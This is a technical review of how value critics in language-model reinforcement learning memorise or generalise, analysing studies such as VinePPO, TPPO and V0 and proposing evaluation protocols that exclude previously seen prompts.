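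Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, took up that question with a measure called stiffness. For two states s and s′, let g(s) and g(s′) be the gradients of the critic's loss at each. Stiffness is the cosine of the angle between them:

ρ(s, s′) = g(s)·g(s′) / (‖g(s)‖ ‖g(s′)‖)

When the stiffness between two states is 1, a small training step that helps on one also helps on the other. At 0 the step has no effect on the other state, and at −1 it does harm. Moon and colleagues averaged stiffness over all pairs in batches of 16,384 states, using agents trained with Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO with separate networks. Average stiffness fell as they increased the number of training levels up to 200. They conclude that the critic memorises more as levels are added, because a fixed amount of play gives it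 fewer examples of each level.

Raileanu and Fergus seem to have found the opposite, with less sign of memorisation as the number of levels grew. Both results could hold, because the ranges of levels tested barely overlap. A critic might rely more and more on recognising levels as their number grows to a few hundred, but be unable to do so with 10,000. Stiffness is also only indirect evidence of memorisation, because it doesn't measure the error on unseen states.

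Stiffness would be harder still to interpret for a language model's critic. Two nearly identical prefixes can both have a true value of 0.5, even if one comes from a response that succeeded and the other from a response that failed. A critic that outputs 0.5 for both gets gradients in opposite directions, so their stiffness is close to −1 even though the critic is right. High stiffness isn't always good either, since Li and colleagues regard the similar gradients of neighbouring prefixes as one reason critics fail to tell those prefixes apart.

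Moon and colleagues' remedy, DCPG, trains the critic less often but on more data each time. Its stiffness was higher than PPG's. They also retested DAAC with the same settings for every game, whereas the original work had tuned them for each game, and DAAC lost its lead. The table gives scores on new levels, scaled so that PPO's score is 100.

| Method | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
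|---|---|---|
| PPG | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| DCPG | not tested | 184.5 |

Better advantages may not explain DCPG's gain. In one variant, Moon and colleagues computed the advantages with a separate critic trained in PPG's usual way, and used the delayed critic only to shape the features it shares with the policy. This variant still did better than PPG on the four games they show, so some of the gain comes from what the policy network learns. That part again matters less when the critic is a separate model. *VinePPO*, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all study critics for language models, and none of them cites either of these two game studies.

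### Error that grows along a response

*VinePPO* extended the question to language models in 2024. It plotted the critic's error against the position of the reasoning step in DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to competition problems. The PPO critic became less accurate at later steps, while estimates from newly sampled continuations became more accurate because the outcome is usually more certain by then.

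*VinePPO* hypothesises that the critic can rely on memory at early steps, which resemble ones in the training data, but must generalise at later steps, which vary more. A further experiment is consistent with this. Raising the temperature makes the policy's choices more random and its responses more varied. When *VinePPO* raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, PPO training diverged, but training with fresh continuations benefited. However, more varied responses would be harder for any inaccurate critic, whether or not it had memorised anything.

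The error could also grow without any memorisation of early steps. In the running example, a critic that outputs the problem's average, 0.3, at every prefix has an error of 0 at the prompt. Once the policy has chosen to substitute or expand, the true value is 0.75 or 0 respectively, and the average absolute error is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36. By the end the true value is 1 or 0, and the average error is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. True values spread out as a solution develops, so the error grows for any critic that does not follow them.

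Li and colleagues found this kind of critic in their own PPO runs. The reference values often jumped between neighbouring points of a response, while most predicted changes were close to zero. They call this value flattening and trace part of it to the copied reward. For a response of T tokens with predictions v₁ to v_T and mean prediction v̄,

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises any variation. In the attempt that substitutes and then slips, a critic that outputs the four true values (0.3, 0.75, 0.75 and 0) has a loss of 0.30, while one that outputs their average throughout has a loss of 0.20.

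That comparison covers a single attempt. Over enough attempts, the true values still have the lowest average loss, so the variance term can't explain flattening when data are plentiful. With one result per prefix, a critic that outputs 0 throughout this attempt has the lowest loss, and its predictions are both completely flat and completely memorised. Flatness alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations, but whether the predictions are near the final result or near some middling value does.

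A second experiment by Li and colleagues makes flattening without memorisation more plausible. They trained critics on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. With the training settings fixed, predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. The agent can return to the same squares, so a single result need not determine the prediction for each square. A critic that had memorised individual results would also tend to make predictions that vary too much from square to square, rather than ones that are too smooth.

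The proposed remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth near the end of long responses. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this reduced the error in how predictions vary within a response by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The policy's average score on maths tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, but the 8B model's rose only from 48.5% to 50.5%. Having fewer points, and so fewer copies of each reward to memorise, can't fully explain the improvement, because three randomly placed points gave a score of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO.

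Length limits could also contribute to errors late in a response. A response that reaches the limit usually fails, even if its reasoning is sound, and the critic has to predict this. In one run, *EasyPPO* (2026) excluded such responses when training both the policy and the critic. Rewards on completed responses improved, but eventually almost every response reached the limit, so the overall reward stayed low.

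### TPPO and the direction of change

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how often a critic correctly predicts whether a stretch of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of success. At five points in the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they sampled eight new responses to each of the same 64 training problems and estimated the value at nine positions per response from 128 continuations. The PPO critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

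The fall is probably real, but the two figures describe different data. The test leaves out stretches where the estimated value did not change, and these became more common as the policy trained, so the number of stretches tested fell from 2,765 to 1,991 out of 4,096. The score also can't show whether the critic has memorised a problem's average success, because that would shift all predictions for the problem equally, and subtracting one prediction from the next cancels the shift.

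Wang and colleagues blame the way the critic represents values, not memorisation. A standard critic produces a separate number for each prefix, and nothing in its design connects one number to the next. Their alternative, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), builds on Bayes' rule. When the policy writes a token a, the log-odds of success change by

log [ Pr(a | s, success) / Pr(a | s, failure) ]

In the running example, all three successful attempts substitute, and so does one of the seven failed ones. The ratio is 1 ÷ (1/7) = 7. The odds of success start at 0.3/0.7 and become 3 to 1 after multiplying by 7, which is a probability of 0.75, as it should be. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up all the numbers so far, and converts the total from log-odds into a probability:

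V̂ₜ = σ(f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ))

Here f is the critic's output at each position and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The critic still trains on the final reward at every position, but with a cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. This design doesn't prevent memorisation, because one large output at the first distinctive phrase would move every later prediction close to 0 or 1.

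Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy to isolate the effect of the design. With the same loss, the standard critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.70% of the time and the cumulative critic 52.71%. On changes larger than one standard error, they were right 51.14% and 53.94% of the time. The improvement is modest, and even the better critic is not far above guessing. When policy and critic trained together, the gap at the last four checkpoints was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points.

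The policies improved much more. Average maths scores rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4B model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8B model. Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the advantage was correct 15 to 20 points more often, but much of this gain may simply come from TPPO converting its predictions to probabilities, which keeps them between 0 and 1. The sign of R − v can only be wrong if the prediction is outside that range or the reference advantage is exactly zero, and an ordinary PPO critic has no such limit on its predictions. In a separate ablation, limiting a standard critic in the same way and giving it the same loss improved the policy, though less than TPPO did.

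### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict errors in different places, so a tester could tell them apart by scoring one critic on three sets of responses.

| Explanation | Responses used in training | New responses to the same problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised responses | Flat predictions near the final result | Large errors | Large errors |
| Memorised averages for each problem | Small errors at the start | Small errors at the start | Larger errors from the start |
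| Predictions that are too flat | Errors grow along the response | Errors grow along the response | Errors grow along the response |

A critic can have several of these faults at once. The tester would have to compare each error with the spread of true values at the same position, because that spread also grows.

Existing results cover parts of this table. The error of Wang and colleagues' own critic also grew towards the end of a response on AIME competition problems used as test data, so memory of those problems can't explain the growth. The PPO critic that Chen and colleagues tested did little better on its training data than on unseen data, so memorisation accounted for little of its error. Neither result rules out that a critic's apparent skill at the prompt comes from remembering the problem. Ruling that out requires a test on prompts the critic has never seen.

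Another approach would be to change only how often the critic trains on each response. If memorised responses are the problem, more passes should lower the error on the training returns while raising the error against reference values. *VinePPO* tried one and two passes per batch when tuning PPO, but chose two based on the policy's performance, which doesn't show how the critic's errors changed.

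## What happens to the scores when previously seen prompts are excluded

Zhang and colleagues scored V0 and a coupled critic under two protocols, one in which test prompts could also occur in the critic's training data and one in which they never did. For the smallest of their three policies, the coupled critic's within-policy AUC dropped from 0.840 to 0.560, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. V0's dropped from 0.913 to 0.710. How much of each drop is due to memorisation depends on what else changed between the protocols.

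### The training runs

The data come from GRPO training on DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of about 17,000 maths problems. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies on it: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They call the Qwen3 model Qwen3-4B-Thinking in the text but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in the tables. *V0.5*, by several of the same researchers, lists the Instruct model as the one used for V0, so the tables are probably right.

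Each policy has about 247 checkpoints, one for every 1,024 samples. If a sample means one prompt, each run covers about 253,000 prompts, or roughly 15 passes through the problem set, with 16 or 17 checkpoints per pass.

Each checkpoint has results from two sets of rollouts, those that GRPO generated for its own training batch and more than 10,000 extra ones on "held-out" problems. "Held-out" seems to mean outside the current batch rather than outside the whole run, because otherwise the first protocol would already keep test prompts out of the critic's training data. Each reference value is the average of ten rollouts.

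### Two ways to choose the test prompts

The first protocol follows the policy's training timeline. At each checkpoint, the tester

1. sets aside the results from GRPO's own batch as the test set;
2. puts about half of the held-out results into a context pool, from which V0 receives 256 problems and results as a record of the policy's ability;
3. draws between 200 and 800 training examples from the other half, with equal numbers of solved and failed prompts.

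This keeps the tested results out of the training data, but not the prompts. A prompt in the current test set may have been a training example at an earlier checkpoint, with a slightly different success rate.

In the second protocol, a strict split, the tester first divides the prompt identities into two sets and reserves one for testing at every checkpoint. About 200 reserved prompts form the test set at each checkpoint. The context pool of about 1,500 results and the 200 to 800 training examples come only from the other set, so a critic never trains on a test prompt, whichever checkpoint attempted it.

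The coupled critic first makes five passes over results from the untrained policy, then five more over new data at each checkpoint, and all its weights are trainable. If it trains on about 500 examples per checkpoint, each of the 17,000 problems comes up about seven times during a run, or 36 times counting repeated passes. V0 trains only a small adapter between two frozen models, which makes memorisation harder but doesn't prevent it. In the ablations, a version with a plain neural network as its adapter reached its best validation score at step 4 and then overfitted, while the final design reached its best score at step 39.

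### The scores under both protocols

| Policy and critic | AUC, timeline | AUC, strict | Cross-checkpoint accuracy, timeline | Cross-checkpoint accuracy, strict | Calibration error, timeline | Calibration error, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, coupled critic | 0.840 | 0.560 | 0.675 | 0.467 | 0.113 | 0.267 |
| 1.5B, V0 | 0.913 | 0.710 | 0.940 | 0.895 | 0.072 | 0.139 |
| 4B, coupled critic | 0.898 | 0.512 | 0.600 | 0.304 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
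| 4B, V0 | 0.904 | 0.689 | 0.884 | 0.804 | 0.098 | 0.138 |
| 7B, coupled critic | 0.830 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 | 0.140 | 0.583 |
| 7B, V0 | 0.879 | 0.693 | 0.956 | 0.840 | 0.099 | 0.165 |

The contrast is most striking at 4B. Under the timeline protocol, the two critics rank prompts almost equally well and have the same calibration error. Under the strict split, V0 still ranks 69% of pairs correctly, while the coupled critic does little better than chance. For each policy, V0 keeps about half of its AUC margin over the chance level of 0.5, while the coupled critic keeps 18%, 3% and 8%.

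V0's cross-checkpoint accuracy falls much less than its AUC. The policy's record shows which checkpoint is stronger even when the prompt is new. The coupled critic's cross-checkpoint accuracy for the 4B policy is 0.304, well below chance, so on new prompts it tends to rate the weaker checkpoint higher.

The coupled critic's strict calibration errors all exceed 0.25, the largest error a constant prediction of 0.5 can have. Uncertainty about a prompt's difficulty can't explain this, since an uncertain critic could predict a value near 0.5, so the coupled critic's predictions must often be confidently wrong. A critic that outputs 0 or 1 at random with equal probability has an expected error of at most 0.5, so the 7B critic's error of 0.583 must also involve a general shift up or down, or predictions outside the range from 0 to 1.

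### Clues from the simpler baselines

Zhang and colleagues scored four other predictors, but only under the timeline protocol. One repeats the prompt's result from the previous epoch (the previous pass through the problems). Another averages the results of the 64 most similar prompts among the latest 2,048. The third is a 72-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics, which scores the prompt without any information about the policy. The last is a critic retrained from scratch at every checkpoint. Each cell in the table below gives the AUC in the first epoch, then over all epochs.

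| Predictor | 1.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous epoch's result | none → 0.835 | none → 0.860 | none → 0.728 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 → 0.818 | 0.652 → 0.861 | 0.683 → 0.754 |
| Reward model | 0.540 → 0.539 | 0.613 → 0.629 | 0.659 → 0.693 |
| Retrained critic | 0.769 → 0.757 | 0.703 → 0.710 | 0.692 → 0.701 |
| Coupled critic | 0.708 → 0.840 | 0.731 → 0.898 | 0.637 → 0.830 |
| V0 | 0.887 → 0.913 | 0.893 → 0.904 | 0.883 → 0.879 |

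For the 1.5B policy, looking up the previous result gives an AUC of 0.835, almost the same as the coupled critic's 0.840. The lookup doesn't use the content of the problem. The gap is wider for the other two policies, at 0.04 and 0.10, but the lookup still reaches most of the critic's AUC.

Lookup works because results persist from one epoch to the next. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this for models learning to call software tools. If every rollout for a prompt succeeded in one epoch, the chance that all would succeed in the next was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn tasks during most of training. They save computation by skipping such prompts for an epoch or two. Their figures cover only fully solved prompts, and results on maths problems may be less stable.

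Some training methods use a lookup on purpose. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a running estimate of the policy's success on each prompt and subtracts it from the reward of a single new response. It updates the estimate only after computing the advantage, so the new result doesn't affect its own baseline. But an estimator that treats every prompt separately can't generalise to prompts without a history, as Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*.

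The coupled critic's AUC is 0.13 to 0.19 higher over all epochs than in the first. By elimination, the main cause is that it had seen the same prompts before. If the policy's results had simply become easier to predict during training, for instance because more problems were either always or never solved, every predictor should have improved, but the retrained critic improves by at most 0.01 and the reward model by at most 0.03. More training data may also have made the coupled critic a better judge of problems in general, but its strict scores rule that out as the main cause.

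The nearest-neighbour method also improves after the first epoch, by 0.07 to 0.21, which is harder to explain. If its buffer holds one result per prompt, 2,048 entries cover only about two checkpoints, so a prompt's previous result should have left the buffer long before the prompt returns.

The retrained critic comes closest to a strict test within the timeline protocol. It starts afresh at each checkpoint and trains on all the available held-out results. If those included results from earlier checkpoints, the critic would train on more and more of the test prompts, and its AUC should rise over the epochs. Its AUC stays flat, which suggests that the critic trains only on the current checkpoint's held-out problems and not on the test prompts. Its AUCs of 0.757, 0.710 and 0.701 are close to V0's strict scores of 0.710, 0.689 and 0.693.

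These results suggest that much of what the timeline protocol measures is familiarity with the prompts. Critics that can use earlier results on the same prompts score between 0.83 and 0.91, while those that apparently cannot use them score around 0.7. Zhang and colleagues present V0's timeline scores as evidence that it tracks a changing policy, and the cross-checkpoint accuracy supports this claim. The high AUC is weaker evidence that V0 can judge a new problem.

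Familiarity with the problems is fine if the critic will only be used on those problems. *V0.5* trains a new version of V0, with the same architecture, on about 424,000 examples from many models' training runs, including runs of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It then uses this critic while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on DAPO-Math-17k. If the earlier runs also used those problems, as the runs used to train the original V0 did, part of the benefit could come from the critic remembering how hard they are. The improvement in the policy would still be real, but it wouldn't show that the critic can judge new problems.

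### Two oddities in the lookup's scores

The remaining timeline scores are below, in the order 1.5B, 4B and 7B.

| Predictor | Cross-checkpoint accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Previous epoch's result | 0.419, 0.427, 0.374 | 0.445, 0.331, 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.597, 0.496, 0.422 | 0.403, 0.295, 0.642 |
| Reward model | not scored | 0.624, 0.594, 0.613 |
| Retrained critic | 0.876, 0.792, 0.854 | 0.187, 0.213, 0.144 |

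The lookup is worse than chance at comparing checkpoints, and noise can explain why. Suppose a policy attempts a prompt in three successive epochs, its true success rate doesn't change, and the three results differ only by chance. The lookup predicts an improvement from the second attempt to the third if the second result was better than the first. But an unusually good second result is more likely to be followed by a worse one. The lookup is right only when the results steadily rise or steadily fall, which is true of two of the six possible orders, so its expected accuracy is one third.

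The lookup's calibration errors seem too large for its AUC. When predictions and reference values lie between 0 and 1, neither can have a variance above 0.25, so a predictor with roughly the right average and better-than-chance ranking should have an error below about 0.5. An error of 0.776 would require the 7B policy's average success to change repeatedly by more than 0.5 from one epoch to the next.

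A different scale is a more likely explanation. *V0.5* codes failure and success as −1 and 1, which makes squared errors four times as large as coding them 0 and 1 would. If the lookup's errors are on that scale, 0.776 is equivalent to 0.194, which is plausible. The coupled critic's strict errors are probably not on that scale, because dividing them by four would make them lower than V0's on the same prompts, even though the coupled critic's ranking is far worse. The comparison with a constant 0.5 is therefore probably still valid.

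### Why the first epoch is not a clean test

V0 already has an AUC of 0.887 in the first epoch for the 1.5B policy, when the policy trains on each problem for the first time and there is no previous result to look up. This doesn't prove that V0 can judge new prompts, because the critic may have seen them before.

The held-out rollouts are one source of earlier exposure. If each checkpoint contributes 500 training prompts drawn at random from the 17,000, the chance that a test prompt has already been used for training rises from zero at the first checkpoint to about 38% at the end of the first epoch, with an average of about 20% over the epoch.

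That is too little to explain V0's score, especially since Zhang and colleagues report an AUC above 0.85 from the first step, when a critic trained strictly in time order would have had almost nothing to memorise. V0 could have seen the prompts in two other ways. All three policies trained on the same problem set, so if a single V0 was trained on all three runs, it could have seen a problem through another policy. And if V0 finished training on the whole timeline before the test, it could also have seen the problem at later checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues say they align V0's training with the policy's timeline, but they also say V0 follows the policy without any weight updates, which would fit a single finished model.

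Alternatively, V0 might judge these test prompts well without having seen them. Its strict score of 0.710 would then have to be low for some other reason, such as a harder test set. The coupled critic's first-epoch score for the 1.5B policy is 0.708, compared with 0.560 under the strict split. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the critic begins with five passes over the untrained policy's results, which may include the test prompts.

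Qu and colleagues give clearer evidence about the first epoch. Their predictor is a small model that learns from one policy's results as that policy trains. In the main maths experiments, which used 40,300 problems, its predictions correlated with actual success rates within a few steps, long before the policy could have attempted every problem. The method chooses the training problems and could choose some twice, so a few may not have been new. But the correlation was also statistically significant on most of the separate benchmarks they tried. Some ability to predict success on new prompts is therefore possible without any record of those prompts, although statistical significance doesn't mean that the predictions are accurate.

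### What else differs between the two protocols

The timeline and strict scores differ both in whether the critic has seen the prompts and in which prompts are in the test. A complete comparison would have four scores for each critic.

| | Test on GRPO's own batches | Test on reserved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Critic has trained on the test prompts | timeline score | not reported |
| Critic has not trained on them | not reported | strict score |

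The choice of test prompts can greatly affect AUC. Suppose a critic knows every prompt's true success rate. If half the prompts have a true rate of 0.05 and half have 0.95, ten rollouts will almost always label them correctly, and the critic's AUC will be close to 1. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, many prompts will be mislabelled by chance, and the same critic will have an AUC of only 0.74. In principle, a harder mix of prompts could lower V0's AUC from 0.913 to 0.710 without any memorisation.

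This explanation fails for the coupled critic. V0 reaches about 0.7 on the same reserved prompts, so they can be ranked, but the coupled critic scores close to chance. Its timeline score must have depended on something that the strict split removed, and the most obvious candidate is prompts it had already seen.

The case is less certain for V0, because no memory-free predictor has been scored on both test sets. The retrained critic provides indirect evidence. If GRPO's own batches were much easier to rank, the critic should have scored well above V0's strict AUC, but it scored only 0.01 to 0.05 higher. However, the critic learns from a single checkpoint's data, so it may just be a weaker predictor than V0 working on easier prompts. Scoring the reward model under the strict split would help distinguish these explanations, because it never trains on any policy's results and any change in its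 AUC would come from the test prompts.

The size of the drop may also not be typical of other coupled critics. Chen and colleagues' PPO critic, discussed earlier, was only slightly more accurate on its training data than on unseen data. But it judged partly written solutions and was trained differently, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### A ladder of exclusions

Excluding previously seen prompts removes the advantage a critic gets from having trained on those exact prompts, but training on related problems can still help it. The table lists possible exclusions from weakest to strongest, with each added to those above it.

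| The tester excludes | The critic can no longer use | What could still help it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested response | That response's stored result | Other results on the same prompt |
| The same prompt at every checkpoint | The prompt's stored success rate | Copies and variants with other identities |
| Near-duplicates | Success rates stored for copies and variants | The usual success rate on problems from that source |
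| The whole source | The source's average | Recognition of problems from pretraining |
| Problems published before pretraining ended | Recognition of those problems | The content of the problem itself |

The timeline protocol makes only the first exclusion, and V0's strict split makes the first two.

Near-duplicates are common in some maths collections. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) pooled several training sets and removed any question whose full text occurred inside another question. This removed 27.2% of the maths problems, largely because many datasets copy from the same competitions and collections. *SABER-Math* (2026) found about 17,000 duplicates across its sources and kept about 283,000 problems. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) collected 20,835 research problems and discarded almost a third of them because different sources often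 state the same open problem in slightly different words. String matching in *Big-Math* (2025), however, found less than 1% duplication.

None of these figures is for DAPO-Math-17k, so they don't show how many of V0's reserved prompts have a near-duplicate in its training data. The possible effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that V0 ranks a pair of prompts with its timeline AUC of 0.913 whenever at least one of them has a near-duplicate. If 10% of the reserved prompts had one, the strict AUC of 0.710 would imply an AUC of 0.66 on pairs where neither prompt has one. If 27% did, it would imply only 0.53. The assumption is close to a worst case, since knowing one prompt in a pair is less useful than knowing both, and a variant is less useful than an exact copy.

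Finding near-duplicates is difficult as well. A common method turns each problem into a vector with an embedding model and treats two problems as duplicates if their vectors are similar enough. To remove overlap with DAPO-Math-17k from another dataset, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) removed exact matches and then applied a similarity cut-off of 0.6. *ResearchMath-14K* used 0.9, because questions from the same paper share so much background text that distinct problems look alike. The two used different embedding models, so their cut-offs aren't directly comparable. *Big-Math* found that even its strictest cut-off grouped dissimilar problems together, probably because many problems are short.

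It isn't always clear whether judging a near-duplicate correctly should count as memorisation. A critic that has seen a problem about the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ divided by 13 can probably judge the same problem with 7¹⁰¹, which takes a little generalisation, unlike recognising the old problem under a new title. A tester could plot the critic's error against each test prompt's similarity to its nearest training prompt, which avoids having to choose a single cut-off for near-duplicates. If the error rises steeply as similarity falls, the critic depends on close matches.

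Excluding a whole source tests for a broader shortcut. A critic could learn that problems phrased like those from a particular school competition are usually easy, and do well on new problems from that competition without evaluating the mathematics. The tester has to remove duplicates first, because a famous problem may appear in several sources.

Pretraining text predates these runs, so it contains no record of how the policies performed in them. But a critic could recognise a well-known problem and infer that the policy has seen it too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tests for this kind of familiarity by giving a model only the beginning of a benchmark problem. After training with deliberately incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieved specific memorised text. Qwen3-8B showed a weaker effect, and the Llama and OLMo models used as controls showed none. V0's three policies, its embedding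 model and the coupled critics also have Qwen architectures, but the test used other Qwen models and didn't include DAPO-Math-17k.

### A matched design that isolates memory

To measure memory alone, a tester would compare seen and unseen prompts of the same difficulty at the same checkpoint. Picking such prompts after the fact is risky, because the two groups may differ in other ways. It is safer to assign them at random in advance:

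1. Group near-duplicates together, and divide the groups at random into halves A and B.
2. Train one critic on results from A only and an otherwise identical critic on results from B only. Keep each critic's unseen half out of its context pool as well.
3. Choose a checkpoint and generate fresh rollouts for prompts in both halves.
4. Score both critics on every prompt.

Each prompt is then seen for one critic and unseen for the other, so its difficulty is matched exactly. For a prompt x with reference value r̄, the effect of memory on the squared error is

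M(x) = (v_unseen − r̄)² − (v_seen − r̄)²

where v_unseen and v_seen are the predictions of the critic that has not trained on the prompt and the critic that has. The noise in r̄ adds the same expected amount to both squared errors and cancels out. If the true value is 0.3 and the two predictions are 0.5 and 0.3, the expected M(x) is 0.04. An average near zero would mean that having seen a prompt gives the critic no advantage. The tester can also average M(x) separately for easy, medium and hard prompts, using a separate set of rollouts to sort them so that lucky results don't affect both the sorting and the score.

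The policy should train on both halves of the prompts or on neither. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's responses to prompts from its reinforcement learning become increasingly similar to one another, while its responses to other prompts stay varied. If the policy had trained only on the half the critic has seen, its results there might be easier to predict, and the tester could mistake this for memorisation by the critic.

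The test also needs enough prompts. With 100 solved and 100 failed prompts, an AUC of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and the difference in AUC between two separate sets of that size has a standard error of about 0.05. A single checkpoint would therefore be enough to detect a drop of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. Using the same prompts for both critics makes the comparison more precise, and so does adding more prompts. Adding checkpoints helps less, because a prompt's results at neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

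Zhang and colleagues already have most of what this design requires. They trained their policies independently of the critics and have results for many prompts at many checkpoints. The main extra work would be training a second critic on the other half of the prompts.

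## What a critic can read to judge a prompt it has never seen

A critic that has never trained on a prompt has no stored result for it, so it must infer the value from what it can read when the prompt arrives. It could use four kinds of information, which differ in the resources they require.

| Information | What has to run first | Why it could help on a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's text | A separate model that reads the text | Topic and wording are related to difficulty |
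| Results on similar past prompts | An embedding model and a search | Similar problems often have similar success rates |
| The policy's activations before it answers | The policy, on the prompt alone | They may reflect what this particular policy can do |
| A trial response | The policy, for one full attempt | It shows how the policy copes with the problem |

A full attempt at a maths problem can take thousands of tokens. A critic that must read a full attempt can still supply a baseline in training, where the policy generates responses anyway, but it is much less useful for deciding which problems to attempt.

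### Similar prompts and the prompt's text

Nearest-neighbour prediction is the simplest way to use past results. It finds the k past prompts whose embedding vectors are most similar to the new one's and averages the policy's results on them:

V̂(x) = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the result on neighbour i, and wᵢ is its weight, which can be equal for all neighbours or larger for closer ones. If every neighbour has a true success rate of 0.3 and contributes one result, the typical error of the average is 0.23 with four neighbours and 0.06 with 64. But a larger k brings in less similar problems.

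The method fails when the new prompt has no close neighbour, because the search returns k prompts even if they are all distant. Suppose all the past prompts are algebra problems, on which the policy averages 0.4, and the new one is about colouring graphs. The 64 nearest problems are then a nearly arbitrary sample of algebra, so the prediction is about 0.4, the policy's average success, and nothing in the output shows that there was no close match. Requiring a minimum similarity would reveal such cases, but the tester would still need another way to predict success on them.

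A critic can also misjudge a new prompt because it closely resembles a familiar one. "How many primes are below 20?" and "How many primes are below 20,000?" differ by a few characters, but the second is much harder for a policy without a calculator. Embeddings mostly capture topic and wording, which are only loosely related to difficulty.

A trained predictor such as V0 can learn which parts of an embedding matter. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) tested a simpler one, a logistic regression that predicts from a question's embedding whether a given language model will answer correctly. The paper compared it with a predictor that uses the language model's own activations.

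### Activations before the first word

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state or activation, for every token. A probe is a small model that learns to predict something from these vectors while the language model stays fixed.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one of the simplest possible probes. They took the hidden state at the last token of each question and averaged it separately over the questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ_true) and incorrectly (μ_false). The difference between the averages gives a direction, w = μ_true − μ_false, and the score of a new question with hidden state h is

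score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score only ranks questions, so it would need rescaling before it could serve as a baseline.

The probe was trained on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested on withheld TriviaQA questions and on five other sets. The table gives the AUC averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The last column gives the AUC for asking the model how confident it is.

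| Test questions | Text embedding | Activations | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (withheld) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The text predictor was ahead for five of the six models on new questions from the training source, so a test that only held out prompts would have favoured it. Its lead disappeared when the subject changed, presumably because it had learned which kinds of trivia each model tends to get wrong.

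Neither method carried over to GSM8K, where no model's AUC rose above about 0.60. Probes trained on GSM8K itself ranked held-out GSM8K problems reasonably well, so the hidden states do contain relevant information, but it lies in a different direction from the one learned on trivia. The directions learned on the smaller question sets were mostly at right angles to one another, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that some of them capture dataset-specific cues instead of general correctness.

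The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, which is low for their size and suggests that they answered without writing out their working. Policies in reinforcement learning usually reason at length, which seems to make success harder to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, predicting whether the majority of five answers would be correct. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. With standard decoding, the network was little or no better than the linear probe. Long reasoning may therefore leave the information in the activations in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

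Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a two-layer network to predict the final reward from a model's hidden state, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. Keeping fewer than 1% of the inputs was enough to hold the AUC roughly constant on validation problems. Across four models, these "value neurons" had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on the maths set MATH500 and 0.59 to 0.66 on the question set ARC.

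Those scores are only slightly better than those from question length alone. Length averaged 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the value neurons and 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, length was the better predictor on both test sets, at 0.77 against 0.71 on one and 0.65 against 0.63 on the other. The value neurons' scores may also be inflated, because they use the pruning level that gave the best AUC.

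The choice of layer may matter. Xu and colleagues read layers 2 to 4, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers predict poorly and that performance levels off around the middle of the network. A probe on early layers could be relying largely on surface features such as length.

Setting these coordinates to zero in one layer at a time cut a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing random coordinates left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these coordinates may overlap with ones that simply have large activations, so the drop doesn't establish that they represent value.

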